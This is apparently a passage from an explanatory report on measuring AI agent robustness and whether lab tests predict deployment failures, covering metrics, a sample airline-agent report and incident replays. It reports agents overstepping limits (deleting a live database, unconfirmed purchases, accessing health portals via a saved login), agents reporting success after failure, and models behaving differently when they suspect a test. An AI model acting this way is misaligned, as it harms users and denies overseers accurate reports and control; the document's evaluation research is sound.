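| Absolute drop | c − p | 10 points | The starting level |
| Relative drop | (c − p) / c | 12.5% | The starting level; also unstable when c is small |
| Perturbed-to-clean ratio | p / c | 0.875 | The same as the relative drop, which is 1 minus this ratio |
| Tasks broken and rescued | Share of the 15 task and perturbation pairs that cross a pass mark, here 6 of 10 | 20% broken, 7% rescued | The size of each change |
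| Worst case | Each task's lowest perturbed rate, averaged | 50% | How common the worst condition is |
| pass^3 | C(s, 3) / C(n, 3) for each task, averaged | 59% clean, 42% perturbed | Whether a failing task fails sometimes or always |
| Added cost | Mean cost of successful perturbed runs / mean cost of successful clean runs − 1 | 25% | Money spent on failed runs |

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Rewording left the success rate at 80%, but "add a bag" fell from 8 successes to 5 while "seat a family together" rose from 4 to 8. Counting broken and rescued tasks separately shows both changes. However, because these counts depend on a pass mark, the fall from 8 to 5, which could easily be chance, counts as much as the fall from 10 to 2 on cancellations.

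Some studies combine both directions into a flip rate, the share of answers that change. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), which tests plain language models rather than agents, found two models that each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6.0 points for one and 8.0 for the other. A flip can replace one wrong answer with another, so the flip rate alone doesn't show how much harm a perturbation does.

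The worst case of 50% is well below the 64% for the most damaging perturbation, because different perturbations do the most damage on different tasks. But as in an automated search, picking the worst of several noisy results makes the agent look less robust than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% under all three perturbations would show a worst case of about 69% with ten runs under each. After finding each task's worst condition, the tester should therefore measure it again with fresh runs.

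*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why the formula for pass^k counts combinations of runs. The clean refund task has 8 successes in 10 runs, so its pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%. This shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky success count raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

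The tester should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Cubing the agent's overall clean rate gives 51%, but averaging pass^3 over the five tasks gives 59%, because the agent never failed two of them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that the same kind of gap appears when runs share a hidden condition, such as the state of a cache. It advises investigating a large gap before treating the runs as independent.

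Two perturbations can rank differently by pass^k than by success rate. The renamed field has a slightly lower success rate than the timeout but a higher pass^3 (39% versus 32%), because all its additional failures compared with the clean runs are in one task. An airline that could route cancellations to staff might prefer failures concentrated in this way.

*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on business software, runs every task five times and reports the mean success rate with a 95% interval. It also reports pass^5, which is simply the share of tasks solved in all five runs, because the number of runs equals k.

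The added cost of 25% assumes that a successful run costs an average of $0.20 when clean and $0.25 when perturbed. If failed runs cost $0.30 when clean and $0.60 when perturbed, total spending per success rises from about $0.28 to $0.51, or by more than 80%. AgentPerturb (Xu et al.) found that Hunyuan-3-High's successes per million tokens fell by 44% under perturbation, although the median cost of its successful runs hardly changed. The mean and median are therefore not enough, and *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field (Xu, 2026), recommends also reporting a high percentile of completion time.

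### Why a weak agent can look robust

An agent that rarely succeeds can show only a small absolute drop in its score. On AgentPerturb's professional tasks, Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0 and GPT-5.6-Sol from 85.5 to 80.6. Kimi-K3 is more robust by absolute drop, losing 1.0 points against 4.9.

Xu and colleagues use the relative drop to keep low-scoring models from looking robust for this reason. Kimi-K3 still looks more robust by this measure, since it lost 2.5% of its score and GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7%. Both differences are also small for 25 tasks that each model attempted once. But GPT-5.6-Sol clearly scored higher under perturbation, by a factor of about two, so almost any customer would be better off with it.

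An agent that is more accurate on clean tasks can still lose more accuracy when the tasks are perturbed. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on clean tasks, but its accuracy fell more when the request contained a false premise.

The perturbed success rate is usually the better number for choosing between agents. The drop in success rate is more useful to a developer, who wants to know how many failures the perturbation added. A report should give the success rates with and without perturbation beside any drop or ratio, so that readers can see how far the rate could have fallen.

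### Why a capped ratio falls below 1 by chance

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, measures robustness as the ratio p/c, capped at 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, repeats this formula, so other testers may adopt it.

The cap keeps lucky perturbed runs from producing a score above 100%, but it removes errors in only one direction. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.7 in both conditions and the tester makes 130 independent runs in each. The uncapped ratio varies around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. After the cap, half of the results are at or near 1 and the rest are below it, so the average is about 0.97 and a perfectly robust agent appears to lose 3% of its performance.

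The bias grows when successes are rare. With a true success rate of 0.2 and the same number of runs, the capped ratio averages about 0.91. Averaging several capped ratios doesn't remove the bias, because each one tends to be too low. The cap also hides real improvements, such as when a rewording makes a request clearer. Reporting an uncapped difference with an interval avoids both problems.

### The reliability surface

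Gupta combines repetition, rewording and faults into one function, the reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, at perturbation strength ε and fault level λ

The strength ε runs from 0 to 1 and is the sum of hand-set weights for the changes applied to a request. For example, light changes such as synonyms count as 0.1, and adding distractions and paraphrases raises the total to 0.2. The fault level λ sets roughly how often tool calls fail. At λ = 0.2, 15–20% of calls fail.

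The surface can reveal an interaction that separate tests miss, such as an agent that handles rewording or timeouts but not both. Gupta also proposes to summarise it by its volume:

V = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∫₁^{k_max} R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

If the largest k is 2, an agent that always succeeds has a volume of 1. Gupta reports 0.900 for the simpler of his two scaffolds and 0.875 for the other. However, he measured only k = 2, three values of ε and two of λ, with neither ε nor λ above 0.2. The formula covers values of ε and λ up to 1, so the reported volumes must depend on extrapolation or on an average over the few measured points.

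Even a fully measured volume would be hard to interpret. The weights behind ε are arbitrary, so relabelling the same changes from 0.2 to 0.4 would alter the volume without any change in the agent. The integral also gives rare and common conditions equal weight. Suppose one agent succeeds in every run without faults and 60% of runs with them, while another succeeds in 80% of both. If half of the test runs have faults, both agents average 80%. But if only 2% of an airline's real requests encounter a fault, the first agent would succeed in 99.2% of all requests and the second in 80%.

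Gupta's grid has six points for each scaffold, so a table of the six success rates would take little more space than the volume, and readers could weight the rates to suit their own systems.

### Princeton's twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness as one part of reliability. They borrowed four groups of metrics from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Metric | Score, from 0 to 1 |
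|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2r − 1)², where r is the task's success rate over repeated runs |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation divided by mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
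| Robustness | Faults | Success with injected faults / clean success, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Success with changed data and tool formats / clean success, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | Success with paraphrased requests / clean success, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
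| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

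The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, files and code. Each agent ran every task five times as written, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It also received five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Separate runs changed date formats and field names, or injected faults into calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence and GPT-4o judged rule violations.

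Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Most agents scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and changed environments, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in how well they handle rewording. The dashboard supports this for the eight agents with the highest overall scores, whose robustness ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 for faults, 0.94 to 1.00 for environments and 0.80 to 0.96 for wording. Across all 15 agents, however, fault scores varied about as much as wording scores. Some of the wording losses may also come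 from paraphrases that changed the task, since the published protocol lists a clean-up step and a minimum length but no check that the meaning stayed the same.

The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore sees a failure in only

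0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of calls. If the software matches the pseudocode, about four in five runs with ten calls contained no fault that the agent could notice. These scores can't establish that agents handle technical failures gracefully, and they don't conflict with the large losses in tests with persistent faults.

The dashboard also includes a weak agent that looks robust. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, has a fault score of 1.00, while one that succeeds on 79.0% scores 0.95. Outcome consistency has a similar weakness, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than several agents that succeed three or four times as often.

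With only five runs, outcome consistency also scores erratic agents too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly. An earlier version of the formula scored such agents too low, giving a task 0 unless all its runs succeeded or all failed. The team corrected this for the final paper.

### Whether high accuracy makes reliability redundant

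Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a model to judge safety. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. The changes to the environment covered few of the disruptions that occur in use. While preparing the final version, they also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a task file or online copies, and they closed these routes.

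A more basic objection is that a sufficiently accurate agent needs no separate reliability score, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can truthfully state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but reply that current agents are far from that level and that two equally accurate agents can still differ in consistency.

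In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. For an airline with 10,000 requests a month, 99% accuracy means 100 failures a month, and 99.999% means about one every ten months. They also concede that progress in reliability is not necessarily slow, even though it is slower than progress in accuracy. If the linear trend in their results continued, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

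The dashboard's data support the objection more than the paper suggests. Across its 15 agents, the overall reliability score correlates with accuracy at about 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from the formula. If an agent always states 100% confidence, its Brier score in this version equals its success rate, so higher accuracy automatically raises its reliability score.

However, the correlation between accuracy and the combined robustness score is only about 0.31, and the objection is weakest for robustness. An agent could complete every clean task and still fail when a customer rewords the request. High accuracy makes a separate robustness test redundant only if the accuracy test already covers the wordings, data and faults the agent will meet, which would make it a robustness test too.

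### A sample report

The report below is for an invented test of the airline's booking agent on 120 tasks, with five runs per task under each condition. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole tasks.

| Condition | Success rate | Drop in points | Tasks broken / rescued | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89% (85 to 93) | – | – | 0 in 600 runs |
| Reworded request | 86% | 3.0 (0.2 to 5.8) | 4 / 1 | 0 in 600 |
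| Renamed field | 88% | 1.0 (−1.8 to 3.8) | 1 / 0 | 0 in 600 |
| Booking confirmation lost once | 84% | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.2) | 5 / 0 | 2 double bookings in 600 |
| Search returns an outdated fare | 66% | 23.0 (16.2 to 29.8) | 24 / 0 | 5 wrong charges in 600 |
| All perturbed, equally weighted | 81% (77 to 85) | 8.0 (5.4 to 10.6) | 34 / 1 | 7 in 2,400 |

A task counts as broken if it passed at least four clean runs and at most one perturbed run, and as rescued if the reverse happened.

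| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 61%, with two runs to choose each task's worst condition and three to measure it |
| Consistency | 71% of tasks passed all five clean runs; 65% passed under all five rewordings |
| Cost of a successful run | Mean $0.21 clean, $0.26 perturbed; median $0.19 and $0.20; 95th percentile $0.38 and $0.81 |
| Cost per success, including failed runs | $0.24 clean, $0.38 perturbed |
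| False statements to customers | 1.0% of clean runs, 4.1% of perturbed runs |
| Task checks | The reference solution passed all 120 tasks and an empty agent passed none; the agent had no access to the answers |
| Variant checks | A saved solution or solver agent completed all 960 variants; the testers rejected 74 others, and a person reviewed 30 of those and found 6 usable |
| Fault checks | Lost confirmation fired in 581 of 600 runs and outdated fare in 588; results include the runs without a fault; success was 88.7% with the injector connected but inactive |
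| Versions | Model snapshot of 2 November 2026, scaffold 2.3, task set 4, injector 1.1, default temperature |
| Limits | 40 steps and 10 minutes per run; 3 automatic retries for model errors and none for tools |
| Seeds and dates | Task data 101–220, injector 1–5; 16–18 November 2026, alternating clean and perturbed runs |

The average drop of 8.0 points depends on the equal weights, and outdated fares account for nearly three-quarters of it, so an airline should expect a larger drop the more often its fares change during a conversation. The interval for the renamed field includes zero, so the test doesn't show that renaming does harm, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 3.8 points either. The 600 clean runs produced no harmful outcomes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% on these tasks.

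## Whether laboratory tests predict failures in deployment

The sample report shows how much worse the airline's agent does when a search returns an outdated fare, but not how many customers the agent will charge wrongly next month. That number depends on how often fares go out of date during real conversations, and on whether the agent responds to a real outdated fare the way it did to the injected one.

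A test can predict failures in deployment in two ways. It can rank agents or versions correctly, so that those with lower scores fail more often in use, or it can reveal particular mistakes that later happen to customers. A test can do either without the other. For example, if rewording lowered every agent's score by the same three points, a rewording test would not help anyone choose between the agents, but the failures it exposed would still be real.

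Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging benchmarks by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used to score them and their ranks on other tasks. The other tasks could be held out, involve a different kind of machine, or be reworded versions with renamed identifiers and added distractions. They call switching to a different kind of machine the most realistic of the three, but all three are still tests, and whether even that one predicts results in deployment still needs to be checked.

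### Three study designs

| Design | Data it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Compare test scores with production failure rates across versions | Scores and audited outcomes for many versions, on similar traffic | Newer versions improve on everything at once |
| Replay past incidents as tests | Reports that give the task, tools, permissions and events before the failure | The tester already knows where the failure is |
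| Forecast before release | A dated forecast, recent traffic, and the same measurement after release | Customers or services change in between |

Comparing versions takes more data than most companies have. If the airline has released eight versions of its agent, test scores unrelated to production failures would still show a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty. Each version's failure rate also has to be estimated. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling a 2% rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 requests per version, and someone has to check the outcomes because agents often report success after a failure.

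Even a high correlation between perturbed scores and performance in production wouldn't show that the robustness test is useful, because a better model usually does better on clean tasks, on reworded tasks and with customers. The test helps the airline choose which version to release only if the perturbed score predicts production failures better than the clean score does.

The quality of the incident report matters most for a replay. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are not sufficient, and that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

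To make a forecast, the airline would combine its test results with its logs. Suppose the logs show that 3% of requests meet an outdated fare and 1% lose a booking confirmation. If the sample report's 86% for reworded requests applies to all the rest, the expected success rate is

0.96 × 86% + 0.03 × 66% + 0.01 × 84% ≈ 85.4%

At 10,000 requests a month, the report's 5 wrong charges in 600 runs correspond to two or three wrong charges a month, and its 2 double bookings in 600 to about one every three months. After release, the airline could audit 1,000 requests to estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If only 75% succeeded, something must have been missing from the tests or the logs.

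### Direct evidence

No published study appears to have compared agents' scores under perturbations or faults with their failure rates in deployment, though several include some of the data needed for that comparison.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses 574 benchmark runs of an analytics agent that serves tens of thousands of people a month at Meta. Using 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run, was enough to estimate the full benchmark score to within about one percentage point on average. This result shows that a smaller test can predict the score on a larger one, but it doesn't show whether either test predicts failures in deployment. Matching the runs with what users experienced would allow a comparison of benchmark scores and deployment results across versions of the agent, which nobody has published.

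It may be that few companies have such a series of scores. Using first-hand data from developers, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 74% of production agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

Rankings don't always carry over even from one test to another. Patel and colleagues describe a competition with 149 teams, whose organizers scored entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. In the planning track, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, and the average hidden score was 11.3 points lower than the public one. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The execution result is too uncertain to show that public scores are useless for predicting hidden ones. But both rounds tested the same kind of industrial task, so hidden scores should be easier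 to predict than performance in deployment.

*DigiData* (2025), which evaluates agents that operate phone apps, found that the share of individual steps an agent got right offline did not reliably predict how models ranked when people judged whether whole tasks had succeeded. Language models that judged the whole task predicted those rankings much better.

The closest thing to a real forecast is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave in production. OpenAI used traffic from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used this way, and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the later production rate more accurately than the previous production rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. It was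 also more accurate than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons.

Chance alone would produce at least 8 wins in 11 comparisons about 11% of the time, so the advantage over assuming that nothing will change is uncertain. OpenAI also made some of its checks when the production rates already existed. Still, it measured the same behaviours before and after release, which no robustness study described here has done. The results concern misbehaviour in ChatGPT and can't show whether a booking agent will recover from a timeout.

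Most outsiders cannot access private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask whether public conversations could be used instead.

### Indirect evidence

Agents' rankings vary between benchmarks, which is good evidence against a general robustness score. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six benchmarks in which correlations between agents' ranks on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. AgentPerturb found almost no relation between models' relative performance losses on its two benchmarks, and *A Jagged Frontier* found that losses changed with the scaffold. If a score does not carry over from one benchmark to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a deployment, such as an airline's customer service agent. A test built on the airline's own tools and scaffold could still predict that agent's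 failures.

A test can use realistic faults without predicting how often an agent will fail in deployment. The bug reports that Zhou and colleagues cite for AgentRobustBench, like those behind MCP-Injector's fault mix, don't show how often problems occur in use. Iannillo and colleagues defend the mix's high share of permanent faults (91.3%) by comparing it with 520 software faults from NASA missions, but only 61.4% of those were reliably repeatable. The NASA figure also counts bugs rather than failed calls, and one bug can cause one failed call or many.

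Gupta advises expecting 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but he never checked this against a deployed agent. The top of the range roughly matches his simulation, where success fell by about 13% under the harshest conditions, which would turn 90% into 78%. But that assumes heavily reworded requests and tool faults in 15–20% of calls are normal in production. Nothing in the experiment supports the lower end of the range.

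Rabanser and colleagues cite real incidents as signs of a gap between benchmark results and performance in deployment: Replit's coding agent deleted a database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. Such cases show that an agent can pass its developers' assessments and then fail in use. To show that the study's twelve metrics would have singled out these agents, someone would have to score them alongside agents that caused no incidents.

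### What incident catalogues leave out

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those had consequences for a real person or organization. They also classified the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, an agent security benchmark. Every case involved an attacker's instruction, so the benchmark covered none of the 92 failures. They write that covering those failures would require changes to workload, state, permissions and recovery, which are the kinds of changes robustness tests make.

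The registry can't supply failure rates, because its counts depend on who publishes and successful safeguards rarely make the news. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

Other collections select their cases differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases that rely on media reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases by the evaluator METR, includes only those in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) derives its failure types from 142 failed benchmark runs, so they aren't independent evidence that benchmarks resemble real use.

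Public catalogues of agent incidents contain almost no failures caused by timeouts or reworded requests. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts 199 incidents by cause. In 25, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient, and in 27 it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that would have applied to a person. In only 2 did the agent cause harm while trying to recover from an error. The low count doesn't show that faults rarely matter, because journalists are unlikely to report small harms, such as an agent booking a worse flight after a search times out.

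Some failures appear neither in the press nor on the company's own dashboard. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in a production agent system. No task visibly failed, no alarm went off, and people discovered the problems hours to months later. A failure rate based on alarms would have counted none of these incidents, so a study using that rate could wrongly conclude that a good test had predicted failures that never happened.

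### Replaying incidents

Wang and colleagues also built ROGUE-AI, a system that uses language models to recreate reported incidents offline as tests. Each test has a matched control that lacks only the hazard reported as the cause. Software checks the final state to determine whether harm occurred. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran agents based on five current models three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

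Here is how three of the incidents translate into robustness tests:

| Incident | Change that exposes it | What the check must inspect | Harm in the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze | The project's tests use the live database instead of a temporary one | Every row in the live database | About half of the runs, and none of 15 control runs |
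| Anthropic's Cowork agent lost a user's documents while reorganizing them | Files are placeholders for documents stored online, so copying them doesn't copy their contents | The contents of the files | All 12 runs of two models, and none of the controls |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals | The browser holds a saved login | A log of the pages opened | 14 of 15 runs, and none of 30 control runs |

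The hazard in these cases is not a reworded request or a timeout. In the Replit replication, the agent had to fix a broken search function. Running the tests was a sensible way to check the repair, but it wiped 1,206 production records. An ordinary success check would cover the search function and could pass the run despite the lost records. Changing the database settings and comparing every record before and after the run would expose the problem.

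The Cowork case is closest to an injected fault. The copy seems to work, the placeholders pass the user's check, and the agent then deletes the originals. This resembles the false booking confirmation in SSCBench, because in both cases a failed step looks successful. A test based on the health-portal case would need to change permissions, and a tester who compared only databases could miss the failure because the agent may not change any data.

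Replays can also fail to reproduce an incident. In one incident, a coding agent destroyed a website's production systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. One replication tested a likely cause, outdated data, by giving agents an old file describing which systems existed. None of the 12 runs caused harm, but that result is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 24%. Wang and colleagues note that many reports describe the harmful command but not the conversation and tool results that led to it, so researchers have to guess them when replicating an incident.

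ROGUE-AI reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of them, or 53%, which is the fairer figure for current models. Another 39 counted only after the researchers tried older or weaker models, gave agents more turns, or restored missing details.

Even that relies on hindsight, because the builders knew which database to connect and which login to leave in the browser, and a tester working before the incident would not. Building the test also involves a lot of judgment. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only 6 of its versions matched them on whether the harm recurred. A stricter study would freeze a set of tests on a certain date and then count how many later incidents those tests covered.

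ROGUE-AI could support such a study. Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models. If the tests predict failures in deployment, agents based on Sonnet 5.5 should cause fewer of these accidents per user than agents based on the older models. Checking this would require usage figures that incident reports don't contain.

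The choice of model may have little effect on harm rates, however. Differences between models accounted for only 2% of the variation in those rates, while differences between replications accounted for 75%. An airline would probably learn more from testing one model with its own databases and permissions than from comparing models with someone else's.

### Two precedents

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. Forty-eight were catastrophic, affecting most or all users. Mishandled non-fatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures, the figure that Netflix's engineers cited. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

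This study is the best historical argument for fault injection because it started with failures in use and worked back to tests that could expose them. Its finding applies well to scaffolds, which contain the same kind of retry loops and error handlers. If a scaffold resends a refund without an idempotency key, it will do so in the laboratory and in production. The finding applies less well to the model's decisions, which can vary between identical runs. Like the agent catalogues, the study describes reported failures, so 92% is not the chance that a mishandled error will cause a catastrophe.

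The other precedent is less encouraging. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image-recognition models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions altered pictures artificially, for instance with blur or noise, while others used naturally different pictures, such as new photographs or video frames. Models that were robust to the artificial changes often handled the natural ones little or no better than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

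Typos and distractions written by a language model may have the same weakness as artificial blur in image tests. An agent could learn to ignore them and still misunderstand real customers. Injected faults are probably less prone to this problem, because an injector can return the exact error message that the real service sends. They can still mislead if the mix of faults in the test differs from the mix in deployment. The comparison with image tests remains an analogy, since nobody seems to have repeated the image study for agents.

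Agent studies that relate robustness to performance in deployment will also need to account for ordinary accuracy. If Taori and colleagues had looked only at raw scores, more accurate models would have seemed more robust almost everywhere.

### Agents that suspect a test

Predictions also fail if an agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. These evaluations look for misbehaviour, so a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to behave well. No one seems to have measured this effect in ordinary robustness tests.

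Fault injection may be particularly likely to make models suspect they are being tested. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, someone asked what makes models mention evaluation in their written reasoning, and one reply gave tool errors as an example.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias a result in either direction. After a lost confirmation, a suspicious agent might carefully reread Ana's booking, although it would have trusted the message in real use, and the test would then underestimate the danger. Another agent might decide that the booking isn't real and stop trying, which would make the test overestimate the danger. If the agent is equally suspicious in clean and perturbed runs, subtracting one success rate from the other may remove part of the bias. If the fault itself arouses suspicion, it distorts only the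 perturbed runs, so the bias remains in the measured degradation.

An agent may also suspect a test when a real service fails, so the difference between how often it does so in testing and in real use matters for prediction. OpenAI's simulation is encouraging because models judged that they were being evaluated about as often as they did in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. The airline could make the same comparison by counting how often its agent's reasoning mentions a test after a timeout in staging and after a real one. The count would miss any suspicion that the agent doesn't write down.

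Models may also recognize a famous incident, but this seems to be a small problem. Three models that were shown the opening of each ROGUE-AI replication named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Those 12 incidents reproduced about as often as the rest.

Some of the precautions that make a staging environment safe can also reveal to the agent that it is not in production. If every customer in the database has an email address at the airline's own domain, the agent has good reason to think that none of them is real. The airline could instead register several ordinary-looking domains and spread the invented customers' addresses among them.
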